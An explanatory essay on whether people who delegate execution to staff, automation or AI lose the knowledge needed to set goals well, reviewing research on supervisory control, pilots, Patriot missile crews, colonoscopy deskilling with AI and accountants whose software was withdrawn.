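# Whether supervisors who only set goals lose the understanding needed to set them well

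## What a supervisor who only sets goals needs to know

Delegation separates choosing a goal from carrying it out. Ministers leave execution, including the small decisions it involves, to civil servants, companies leave it to contractors, and more and more people leave it to software. Writers on automation and management have worried for decades that people who only set goals gradually lose the understanding of the work they need to set them well. Their opponents reply that people have always directed work they could not do themselves, often with success.

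The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reports that he had AI systems add whole features to some of his projects and did not review the code. This worked surprisingly well, but he lost track of what the programs could do and how they did it. Each new feature became harder to reason about, and eventually he could no longer make "confident decisions about where to go next", which was the one job he had kept. Willison treats this as an example of cognitive debt, the gap between what people understand of a system and what they need to understand to work on it. He was reporting on his own experience and measured nothing.

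As machines do more of the work, it becomes more important to know whether people who hand over execution generally lose the knowledge they need to set goals. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 the company's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code its engineers merged, and that in engineering work "humans supply the goal, but they no longer need to supply the method". *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) concludes from experiments on human-AI teams that people should move toward specifying and checking work, but finds little sign of that shift so far in labour-market data.

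### Supervisory control

Engineers described this kind of job long before AI could write software. In 1983 the US National Research Council brought nine specialists together to discuss people who oversee automatic machinery. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of that meeting, uses the term supervisory control for a person instructing and overseeing an automatic system that does the direct controlling. The person sets the starting conditions, adjusts them now and then and reads the information the system returns, while the computer senses the process and acts on it without waiting for approval of each step. The term comes from the office, where a supervisor gives general directives and staff turn them into detailed actions and summarize the results.

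The supervisor's work runs in a cycle of five functions:

1. plan, which includes setting subgoals;
2. instruct the computer;
3. monitor what it does, with minor adjustments;
4. intervene when necessary;
5. learn from the experience, so as to plan better.

Sheridan's own short statement, *Automation*, lists six functions because it separates diagnosing a fault from intervening to fix it. These functions affect one another at different speeds. Monitoring and adjusting alternate quickly, intervention leads to new instructions after a longer delay, and learning feeds back into planning most slowly. Planning therefore starts each cycle but draws on what the supervisor learned at the end of earlier ones. Sheridan and Hennessy add that goals pass down through such a system while resources and limitations come up from below.

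A supervisor who plans and instructs, but no longer monitors or intervenes, can learn only from what others choose to send. The planner in this scheme sets subgoals within a task that someone else has already chosen, and a supervisor who only sets goals is further from the process than the planner is. Sheridan and Hennessy noticed a related difficulty with layered systems, in which activity at one level tends to be obscure from another. This separation is efficient in normal operation, but when something goes wrong, it makes the state of the system very hard for the supervisor to assess.

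### Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation"

The classic account of what supervisors lose is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), by a psychologist at University College London. It covers operators in process plants, such as chemical works, with some examples from the flight deck. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the machinery and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argues in four steps that this is a bad arrangement.

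Someone who learns to run a plant builds up a set of propositions about how it may behave and uses them to generate strategies. Bainbridge held that this knowledge develops only through use and feedback about whether it worked. People taught the same material in a classroom, without practical exercises, will probably not understand much of it, because they have no framework that gives it meaning.

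How efficiently people retrieve knowledge depends on how often they use it. Bainbridge gave the example of a school subject that her readers had once passed an exam in and not thought about since. An operator who has watched an automatic plant for years may therefore know less about it than when they last ran it manually.

Even a well-practised operator needs time to absorb the current state of the plant. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Their mental picture consisted of predictions and decisions about the process rather than raw readings, and nobody can build that picture in the first seconds of an emergency.

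Finally, the damage may stay hidden for a generation. The operators who monitored automated plants in Bainbridge's day had once run them by hand, and she reported some concern that the automated systems were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have. On this view, early success with automation is weak evidence that the arrangement will last.

Bainbridge drew on other people's studies and her own knowledge of industrial plants, and ran no experiment for the paper. She was also writing about people who must take over the controls, often quickly, whereas a goal-setter seldom has to do so and may have weeks to decide. She concluded that people working without time pressure "can be impressive problem solvers". In a study she cites, Johannsen and Rouse (1981) found that pilots using autopilot reported less depth of planning when the trouble lay in the flying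 environment, but more planning when the aircraft itself had an emergency, presumably because the autopilot left them free to think. Delegation can likewise free up time for the thinking that goal-setting needs. Applying Bainbridge's conclusion to goal-setters therefore requires a separate argument.

### The argument extended to goal-setters

Suppose the director of a hospital orders her surgeons to cut waiting times by a third. To set that target well she has to know whether the operating theatres and staff could meet it at all (feasibility), and what the push would crowd out, such as follow-up care or training (side effects). She has to know the present state of the queue, including which patients are in it. And she needs some idea of what would show that the target was a mistake, so that she knows when to change it. None of this requires her to hold a scalpel. The worry is that people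 who have worked on the wards pick up much of it without trying, and that people who have not, or who left long ago, do without. Set out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Choosing good goals takes knowledge of what is feasible, what it costs and what harm it may do.
2. People get much of that knowledge by carrying goals out.
3. When they stop carrying goals out, the supply stops.
4. Reports and training do not replace it.
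5. A goal-setter who lacks the knowledge comes to depend on those who have it, so that her authority becomes nominal: she still signs, but the content of the decision comes from below.

Almost everyone agrees that setting goals requires some knowledge of the work, but people disagree about how much and in what detail. When Anthropic (2025) interviewed 53 of its engineers and researchers, one compared writing code by hand to managing linked lists, a basic data structure that programming languages now handle automatically. This person was glad to have learned it but felt no need to keep doing it. Another accepted the comparison but pointed out that most engineers lost a deep understanding of computer memory when languages began handling such tasks for them.

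The management scholar Henry Mintzberg is the firmest defender of the view that execution supplies the knowledge needed to set goals. *Rethinking Strategic Planning*, his 1994 attack on corporate planning departments, calls the opposite belief the "fallacy of detachment". Good strategists, he wrote, immerse themselves in daily detail and work out the strategy from it. They also act in order to think, trying things and letting the experiments that work gradually become the strategy. Because this is goal-setting in the full sense, Mintzberg is a better source here than Bainbridge, although his article is a polemic and supports the point mainly with anecdotes and references to earlier studies.

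The mechanism he had in mind also appears at a smaller scale. An engineer told Anthropic that debugging a hard problem means reading a lot of documentation and code that turns out not to matter, but "this entire time you're building a model of how the system works". Much less of that happened when Claude went straight to the problem. According to *My research process*, an essay on how researchers acquire judgment, choosing a problem is also largely a learned skill, and it takes a long time to learn because a researcher may see within hours or days whether an experiment was well designed but wait months or years to find out whether the project was worth doing. If that is right, people who set goals get fewer lessons than people who execute, so losing any would hurt them more. The essay also recommends mentors and published papers as faster ways to learn than one's own projects, so it only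 partly supports the argument.

Whether supervisors stop gaining understanding when they hand over work, and whether that matters, depends on the tool. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which students who handed arithmetic to calculators improved at operations and problem-solving. They suggest that AI that writes or reasons might differ because calculators left people to compose their own thoughts, but they call this a hypothesis with early and methodologically limited support.

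The argument depends mostly on the claim that reports and training cannot replace direct involvement in the work. Mintzberg quotes the opposing case from Marianne Jelinek, who argued in 1979 that administrative systems capture knowledge about a task, and that managers can truly direct policy precisely because they are "no longer wholly immersed in the details". He answered that the hard data in such systems arrive late, leave out whatever can't be counted, and lump together cases that differ in important ways. A better system might fix some of these faults, but Bainbridge raised a doubt that applies even to good reporting. People remember information better the more they have had to work out its meaning, so an operator may learn little about a process from a display so clear that it takes no thought.

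Reports may also describe a job differently from how anyone does it. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, distinguish work-as-imagined, how people think a job is done, from work-as-done, and argue that the two always differ. They cite a study of anaesthetic teams who received new monitoring equipment for heart surgery. Before every operation, the teams used an elaborate routine to rearrange the display into something usable, which they came to call the "normal" screen. A manager who heard only that operations were going ahead on the new equipment would have had no reason to suspect a fault in it.

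Even honest and diligent subordinates cannot report everything they know. Some of it is what the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge, know-how that its holder cannot fully put into words. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell", and gave the example of picking out a familiar face among thousands, usually without being able to explain how. It remains open how much of this knowledge a supervisor needs to set goals.

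People assert the last premise most readily. *The oversight paradox* (World Economic Forum, 2026), an opinion article, says that oversight by someone who can no longer do the work "stops being a safeguard and becomes a signature". But ignorance alone does not take away real authority, meaning effective control over what is decided. An ignorant director can still impose a foolish target and make everyone meet it. Her authority becomes nominal only if she also defers to the people who know. Deference is not always a defect, and one of Mintzberg's two remedies for detachment is to let the implementers formulate strategy. So the argument predicts two different failures, setting bad goals and adopting other people's goals, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

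### Execution, monitoring and goal-setting as things to measure

A study of delegation can test whether people still do the task well unaided (execution), whether they notice and correct errors when something else does it (monitoring), or whether they choose well what to pursue (goal-setting). Researchers have mostly tested execution and monitoring, which are easier to score. They can check a diagnosis or a response to an alarm against a right answer, but often can't tell for years whether a goal was well chosen. Much of the recent writing on AI is also about monitoring. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, programs that carry out many steps on their own, and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". By oversight they mean monitoring, validating, intervening and overriding. A person could lose all of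 these abilities and still judge well which projects an agent should work on, and the reverse is also possible.

Goal-setting can be measured. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had gone off on a detour, showed its models only the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the human had chosen better. In April 2026, it preferred the best model's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, where the researcher's move had been strong, it preferred the models' choices only about 20% of the time. These are choices of direction within a project, so they are closer to Sheridan's subgoals than to the choice of the project itself. The test also compared people with machines, whereas testing the five premises requires comparing people who still do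 the work with people who have stopped.

### Deskilling, never-skilling and knowledge that goes out of date

Two terms from medicine describe what a goal-setter may lack. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits Berzin and Topol with introducing them together. Deskilling is the loss of a skill through disuse. Never-skilling is the failure to form a skill because someone or something else does the work that teaches it. (A companion term, mis-skilling, covers bad habits that people learn from a machine's errors.) Researchers can detect deskilling as a decline in the same people over time. To detect never-skilling, they have to compare people with an earlier cohort or with colleagues who learned by hand, because people who never had the skill show no decline. Bainbridge's generation of former manual operators faced deskilling, while their successors faced never-skilling. Never-skilling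 can affect senior people too, since a clinician with decades of practice may still meet a condition they never learned to reason about.

Knowledge can also go out of date without being forgotten, because the work changes and a person who no longer does it goes on believing what used to be true. Tests of memory or skill would not detect this, since the answers were correct when the person learned them. AI is an extreme case. Anthropic reports that in March 2024 its model Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 could complete tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take twelve hours. A manager who perfectly remembered what these systems could do in spring 2024, but had not used one since, would by 2026 be rejecting goals that were well within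 reach.

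## Whether watching a machine teaches what operating it teaches

Experimenters can test Bainbridge's claim that people come to know a system by using it. They have some people run a machine and others watch it, then change how the machine behaves and see who notices first. *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems* (Kessel and Wickens, 1982) reports such an experiment with 18 people. Those who controlled the system detected changes faster and more accurately than those who monitored it. People who had controlled the system first were also better at monitoring it later, but monitoring it first did not help people who later took the controls.

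### Controllers and monitors

*The Internal Model*, Kessel and Wickens's earlier conference report of what appears to be the same experiment, describes the set-up. University students used a joystick to keep a cursor on a target that wandered across a screen. About five times in each 150-second trial, the computer made the cursor respond so sluggishly that a person had to steer well ahead of the target. Students pulled a trigger when they noticed the change. Monitors had the same trigger but watched an autopilot steer. Over six days, one group controlled for three days and then monitored for three, another did the reverse, and a third monitored throughout.

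The group that monitored throughout did no better in the second half than in the first, despite three days of practice. Students who had spent those three days controlling monitored better than beginners did. Former monitors had at most a slight advantage on their first day at the controls, and it was gone by the next. Each group had only about six people. The difference between controlling and monitoring was very unlikely to be chance (p < .001), but the evidence that skill from controlling carried over to monitoring was weaker (p < .05).

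*The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload* (Wickens and Kessel, 1977) explains such results using the idea of an internal model, a person's mental picture of how a system normally behaves and how much it varies. People notice a failure when what they observe departs far enough from this picture. Someone at the controls should form a sharper picture, because they know their own inputs and can compare them with the system's output. Someone who is only watching and sees the cursor swerve can't easily tell whether the autopilot is correcting an error or something outside has pushed the cursor off course. The person at the controls can also test a suspected failure by moving the stick, and can feel their own hand working differently.

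Monitors have some advantages in this theory. They have less to do, and the error may stay visible on the screen, whereas a controller who adapts quickly may correct it without realising that anything has changed. Wickens and Kessel also thought that when a change goes unnoticed for long enough, a person begins to see it as part of normal operation. In their experiment this took seconds. If the same happens over years, a supervisor who misses a slow decline at first may become less able to see it.

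Kessel and Wickens at first attributed much of the controllers' advantage in detecting failures to the feel of the stick. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on how people detect failures, reports that they tested this by removing the stick's resistance and were surprised that detection did not suffer. The one-way transfer is also evidence that feel was not the whole explanation, since former controllers kept an advantage when they were no longer steering. They had apparently learned what to look at. Kessel and Wickens reported that monitors with manual experience relied on different perceptual cues from monitors without it.

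Other experiments found the opposite. Gawron describes one from 1977 in which Ephrath and Curry had 15 professional pilots land a simulated aircraft with no visibility. The pilots took longer to detect failures in the part of the flying they were doing by hand, and these were the only failures they missed altogether. William Rouse suggested in 1981 that controlling a system helps people notice trouble if it gives them useful cues and leaves them enough attention to use them. Landing an aircraft blind leaves little attention to spare, unlike steering a cursor. This gives some support to Jelinek's view that managers direct better when they are not completely immersed in the details.

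Partial involvement may be enough. In a study from 2000 that Gawron also reviews, 30 maritime students diagnosed faults in a ship's systems with one of two computer aids. One diagnosed the fault by itself, and the other required the student to enter values from the affected subsystems first. Both gave the same advice, yet students with the fully automatic aid took more wrong actions. When the experimenters removed the aids, students who had entered the values approached the problem in a more structured way.

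### Situation awareness

A person can understand a system well in general and still not know what it is doing now. Researchers call this moment-to-moment knowledge "situation awareness", which means perceiving what is going on, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. A supervisor who has lost it is "out of the loop" and no longer follows what the automatic system is doing or why.

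In 1995 Endsley and Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that reasons from stored rules, and then had the program fail. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended on how much control they had kept while the program was working. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause of the loss was the shift from processing information actively to receiving it passively. That shift would also explain the result with the maritime students.

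A hospital director who has lost track of the waiting list can ask for the figures. Losing situation awareness should therefore hurt goal-setters less than losing the internal model, provided they realise they need to ask and can understand the answer.

### Airline pilots without their automation

Airline pilots supervise automation for years, much longer than the days laboratory subjects spend learning a task. In a study published in 2014, Stephen Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and his colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a full simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, most of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which works out the route and follows it.

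A Flight Safety Foundation article on Casner's study cites a 1971 report on pilots who had stopped flying for four months. The pilots kept their hand-eye skills surprisingly well if they had learned them thoroughly, but they had become worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of where they were in them.

Casner's team found much the same pattern in pilots who had never stopped flying. The researchers had the pilots fly by hand, then navigate by radio beacon without the computer. Finally, they secretly switched off the warning system and had the pilots deal with faulty instruments.

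| Task | Errors |
|---|---|
| Hold course on arrival, by hand on basic instruments | 1 of 48 assignments |
| Stay on the descent path to the runway, by hand on basic instruments | 2 of 16 pilots |
| Tune a radio beacon | 1 of 16 pilots |
| Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 pilots |
| Identify the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 pilots |
| Fly the published heading after abandoning it | 6 of 16 pilots |
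| Keep to the assigned altitude with a faulty altimeter | 12 of 16 pilots |
| Keep to the assigned heading with a faulty heading indicator | 6 of 16 pilots |
| Avoid the edge of a stall with false airspeed readings | 15 of 16 pilots |

After abandoning a landing, pilots in one of the two hand-flown conditions strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed on 12 of 32 occasions. Their navigation errors were more serious, and only one pilot made none. The pilots still knew how to work the beacon equipment, but they failed to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what had to happen next.

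When given faulty instruments, almost every pilot said aloud that something was wrong, but fewer investigated. Five of the 16 never compared the bad altimeter with the good ones in the cockpit, and all five left their assigned altitude. The airspeed test was harder because every airspeed reading in the cockpit was false. Casner told Inside Science that pilots had "pretty good awareness of problems" but were weaker at troubleshooting, and that "we're not really teaching" them how to plan an investigation. Pilots who had practised with puzzling instruments in refresher courses did no better than the rest.

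These results may therefore reflect both deskilling and never-skilling. All 16 pilots said they had trained thoroughly in beacon navigation, but none still practised it, so forgetting is a plausible explanation there. Most had also trained with puzzling instrument readings, but perhaps only those caused by a few familiar failures. The study tested each pilot once and had no comparison group of pilots who still navigated by hand, so it cannot show how much anyone's skills had declined. The small sample is normal for the field because realistic simulator studies are expensive.

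The researchers also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time when the computer was navigating and 5% of the time when they had to navigate themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of .56) and set off more stall warnings (.76). Casner's team suspected that these pilots had fallen out of the habit of following what the computer did, and that their skills had declined as a result. If so, attentive supervision would preserve knowledge. But the team measured mind wandering and errors in the same sessions, and a pilot who is generally less attentive would show more of both.

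Designers meant cockpit automation to free pilots to think ahead. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, a companion study found that pilots' minds sometimes wandered instead during uneventful stretches. Bainbridge had cited pilots who did use such free time to plan, but they were in an emergency and had an obvious reason to.

### Planning a flight

Planning a flight is closer to setting goals than flying one is, because the pilot has to judge whether the trip is feasible and what could go wrong, and may decide not to go. For *Cognitive skill degradation*, a master's thesis at Iowa State University, Volz (2018) first interviewed pilots about how they plan flights. The pilots liked to let software do the exact arithmetic while they made a rough estimate to check whether its answer looked right. They thought beginners should learn to calculate by hand first, because that would teach them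 to estimate and to notice a wrong number.

Volz then ran a nine-week experiment with students who had never planned a flight. Of the 59 who started, 46 finished all five sessions. One group used a pilot's circular slide rule in every session. Another alternated between the slide rule and a tablet that did the same calculations. The third used the slide rule in the first and last sessions and the tablet in the three in between.

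The tablet group fell from 78% correct in the first session to 37% in the last. The group that always used the slide rule fell from 73% to 50%, and the alternating group from 75% to 47%. The tablet group's fall was significantly larger than the slide-rule group's (p = .045), but the three groups' final scores did not differ significantly. By the end, the tablet group also took longer than the slide-rule group (10 minutes versus 6.8) and found the work harder.

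The slide-rule group's results are hard to explain by disuse alone. Nearly all of the group's decline came between the first session and the second, and it recovered none of that loss in three more sessions of practice. Volz suggests this happened because nobody told the students whether their answers were right. If so, a person can keep doing a task and still lose the skill, which fits Bainbridge's point that people need feedback as well as use.

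Despite its subject, the experiment measured execution. Students were given the wind, speed and distance and calculated a heading or a quantity of fuel. They did not choose a destination or decide whether to cancel a flight, and the experiment did not separately test the estimating that the pilots valued. The results show that arithmetic skills can fade quickly in beginners, but not whether pilots who can no longer do the calculations become worse at judging which flights to make.

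### Which stage of the work to hand over

An automatic system may do only some stages of a job. In a hospital, one machine might flag abnormal symptoms, another make a diagnosis from them, a third recommend a treatment, and a pump deliver it. In 2014 Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments that compared lower with higher degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it did more within a stage or took over later stages.

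Onnasch and colleagues found that more automation correlated with better performance while the system worked (an average rank correlation of .51, on a scale from −1 to 1), but with worse performance when it broke down and people had to do the task themselves (−.34), and with lower situation awareness (−.29). Johnson (2025) still cites the study for this trade-off. The damage seemed greatest where automation went beyond analysing information to selecting the action. In the six experiments that crossed from analysis to action selection, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −.90. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that choosing an action yourself keeps you aware of the situation in a way that reading an analysis does not.

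If that is right, it matters a great deal to goal-setters, who leave the choice of actions to others. But only two of the six experiments reported how people performed after a breakdown, so the −.90 is based on very little evidence. Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that anyone can use such experiments to predict performance in complex working systems, which they think differ in kind from simple ones.

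### Patriot crews

The Patriot air-defence missile shows what can happen in a working system when people become supervisors and their training does not change to match. *The Human Side of Automation*, a US Army Research Laboratory report by Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), describes how the crew's job changed. Gun crews fired at whatever threatened them. Missiles cost too much for that, so missile crews had to decide which unit should fire at which target, and from the early 1980s Patriot's software took over part of that decision. The crew's work shifted from fighting single targets to managing a pool of resources. Hawley and colleagues think the Army had little choice, because threats now arrive too fast for people to handle without automation.

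In both wars with Iraq, the Patriot missile system successfully engaged ballistic missiles in a fully automatic mode while its operators monitored it. It also fired on friendly forces, particularly in the war that began in 2003, after misclassifying what it was tracking. Army boards of inquiry named the crews' training as a contributing factor and criticised practices that "emphasize rote drills rather than high-level judgment".

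Hawley and colleagues explain that a crew needs to know the facts and rules of air defence, judge what to do in a given situation, and carry out that decision on the console. The Army taught the facts in classrooms and the console in simulators, but gave little time to judgement, the part of the job that most needed a human. Its training concentrated on the parts that were easiest to automate.

This looks like never-skilling, since the crews could not lose judgement that nobody had taught them. The teaching was also partly at fault, and rote drills might have produced poor judgement in gun crews too. The report draws on other people's research and its authors' observation of training. It did not test whether better-trained crews would have held fire.

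Hawley and colleagues base their proposed remedy on Sheridan's cycle of supervisory functions. They suggest teaching operators to monitor and intervene first and to plan last, with periods of work in between, over the course of a career. They also cite research suggesting that highly skilled people need not stay so close to the work, because they keep track of a situation with less effort and regain their grasp of it faster after an interruption. Like the one-way transfer that Kessel and Wickens found, this suggests that people who have done the work can step back from it with less risk, but it gives less reason for confidence about successors who start as supervisors.

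### From taking over to setting goals

Planning and diagnosis seem to be easier to lose than manual skill. The evidence is only suggestive, since it comes mainly from 16 pilots, with some support from the 1971 study. But it would be a concern for goal-setters, because their work is more like deciding what should happen next than holding a course.

Almost all these experiments tested whether people could notice a fault or take over a task, usually under time pressure and without help. The pilots would probably have avoided many of their errors if they had had a goal-setter's time and colleagues to consult. But how a system will respond to an intervention is harder to look up, and the hospital director needs to know this before she orders a cut in waiting times. So the joystick experiments may be more relevant to her than they seem, even though they measured monitoring.

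A supervisor who sets a hospital's targets does more than monitor it. She sees how the hospital responds and adjusts the targets, so she controls something herself, though her feedback is slower and harder to read than a cursor on a screen. She may learn a lot this way about how her organisation responds to targets while knowing little about the wards. To find out whether that is enough to set good targets, researchers would have to ask people who have run a process and people who haven't to set targets for it, and then score the targets.

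## Loss of skill among professionals who work with AI

Some of the best evidence on whether professionals lose skill when they work with AI comes from colonoscopy. A doctor passes a camera through the patient's large bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can now analyse the video and mark anything on the screen that looks like an adenoma. Researchers score doctors by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with better protection against bowel cancer.

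### The Polish colonoscopy study

Four Polish centres installed an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before and after installation. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years' experience on average. The researchers left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after installation, to give the doctors time to get used to the system.

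| Examinations without AI | Before AI arrived (795 patients) | After AI arrived (648 patients) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with at least one adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% | .009 |
| Adenomas per examination | 0.54 | 0.43 | .07 |
| Advanced adenomas per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 | .92 |
| Patients with cancer | 6 | 8 | .35 |

The adenoma detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). When Budzyń and colleagues used a regression to adjust for differences between doctors and for patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after AI was introduced (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

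Critics doubt that AI caused the fall. The later patients included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, but were also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer. The regression adjusted for age only by dividing patients at 60. In the commentary *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Stanford gastroenterologist Zhou (2025) argues that other differences between the groups probably remained. Zhou also points out that the study did not report withdrawal times, or how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they drew the camera back. Shorter inspections could have lowered detection even if the doctors had lost no skill.

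The doctors were also busier. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. Poland had suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists.

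Results from the days with AI make the cause harder to identify. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients on those days, which was no better than before they had AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have overstated the benefits of AI, because using it made doctors worse at the examinations used for comparison. But the figures would be the same if adenomas had become rarer or harder for everyone to find in early 2022, and AI had made up for about half of the resulting drop in detection.

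Much of the fall also came from a few people. The five female doctors' detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The centres with the highest rates at the start had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, although only four of the 19 doctors improved.

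Another objection, which Margondai and colleagues repeat, is that the secondary outcomes did not fall significantly, as they should have if doctors had lost skill. This is only partly convincing. Adenomas per examination fell by a fifth, about the same proportion as the detection rate, and the study may have been too small to confirm the drop. Advanced adenomas, which are larger or more dangerous, did not fall, though doctors found too few of them to rule out a sizeable change. If doctors did get worse, they may mainly have been missing small growths.

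Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may not have lost skill. Osmani doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose it in three months, and thought the doctors might have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that reliance on AI left doctors less motivated and less focused without it, which is more a change in attention than in ability. In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose a "skill reallocation", in which doctors with AI spend less effort watching each frame and more on exposing the whole bowel lining and deciding what to do about what they find. Supervisors hope for this kind of shift when they delegate, but the letter's writers had no data showing that it had happened. In their reply to van de Sande and other correspondents, Budzyń's team described their study as a way of generating hypotheses.

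### Later studies of colonoscopy

If doctors lose skill by using AI, they should perform worse after it is removed than they did before it was introduced. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues tested this at three Norwegian clinics in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026). (Mori also worked on the Polish study.) Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which a doctor found at least one polyp (a growth) of 5 millimetres or more.

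| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between individual doctors, the researchers found no reliable change in either group's performance between the start and the end. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' decline may have lasted only while they were using AI on other patients. That would fit a lapse of attention better than a loss of knowledge.

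The Norwegian result leaves open whether doctors lose skill by working with AI. AI had not helped the experienced doctors, so they may never have relied on it. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The count also left out polyps under 5 millimetres, which AI helps most with. Among the experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the change in the odds of finding a polyp ran from 24% lower to 12% higher, so a moderate decline remains possible.

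*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) covers three years at one centre in Japan. The centre had AI in half its examination rooms, so doctors worked both with and without it, as in Poland. Their detection rate without AI did not decline. Doctors who started with high rates maintained an improved rate, and the others' rates did not change significantly. This counts against the idea that alternating between working with and without AI is enough to make doctors careless. However, Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may improve for other reasons over three years, which could hide a loss of skill.

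Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noted that doctors in the Japanese data found 31 invasive cancers without AI and only 16 with it, in two groups of 2,356 patients. They suggest that AI may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. Okumura's team answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers were small and that the groups probably differed in unmeasured ways. The cancers averaged about 20 millimetres across, so doctors should not have needed AI to see them.

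The adenoma detection rate is a useful target probably because it reflects how carefully a doctor has looked. Henry and East warn that if AI raises the rate by finding more tiny adenomas, the rate may no longer indicate how well doctors are preventing cancer. A head of department who sets this target needs to know that, but could learn it from a medical journal without performing a colonoscopy.

Some evidence also points against never-skilling. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors who learned colonoscopy with AI and three who learned without it. In their first 1,000 examinations after training, all without AI, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. The AI-trained doctors also seem to have inspected the bowel for about a minute longer, although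 many of the times were missing. Orzeszko and colleagues think frequent alerts during training taught these doctors to look more thoroughly. With three doctors in each group and no random assignment, the difference could also come from the individual doctors.

Most research on trainees cannot show whether working with AI weakens their skills. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a meta-analysis of randomised trials, found that none of the trials had tested the doctors later without AI. Oleksiw, Rex and colleagues (2026), in *UPSKILLING OF OPTICAL DIAGNOSIS PERFORMANCE OVER TIME WITH COMPUTER ASSISTED DIAGNOSIS USE*, report that doctors got steadily better at identifying types of polyp by eye when AI advised them. Their accuracy without AI did not rise significantly, so they may only have become better at using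 the advice.

### Accountants who lost their software

Doctors in these studies kept examining some patients unaided, or stopped for only a few months. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, studied accountants at an IT services company who had handed over much more. Software, which was conventional automation rather than AI, handled the company's accounting for fixed assets (long-lasting property such as equipment). According to Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, the accountants had used it continuously for more than a decade. When managers discontinued it, the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues call this latent deskilling, because nobody sees the loss until the system is gone.

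In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), the same researchers explain how the loss can reinforce itself. People have good reason to rely on software that works well, but over time they and their organisation become complacent. They pay less attention to what the software is doing, do less to maintain their competence and check its output less carefully. As their skills decline, they depend more on the software, and because they are checking less, they and their managers may not notice the decline. The researchers built this model from a case study, so it is a plausible explanation but does not measure how strong each link is.

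This case comes closer to goal-setting than the colonoscopy studies do. Managers decided to drop the software, and the disruption that followed suggests they did not know how much their staff had forgotten. If so, they misjudged what was feasible. But they lacked knowledge of their staff's abilities, which they might have gained by having the accountants work without the software for a week. They did not necessarily need to know how to do the accounts themselves.

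Rinta-Kahila (2024) reports that the accounting manager still considered the software highly beneficial and blamed complacency for his team being caught off guard. Penttinen argues in *Technology-induced erosion of skills* that people have to let some obsolete skills go to benefit from automation at all. He thinks the problem arises when they remain accountable for work they no longer understand well enough.

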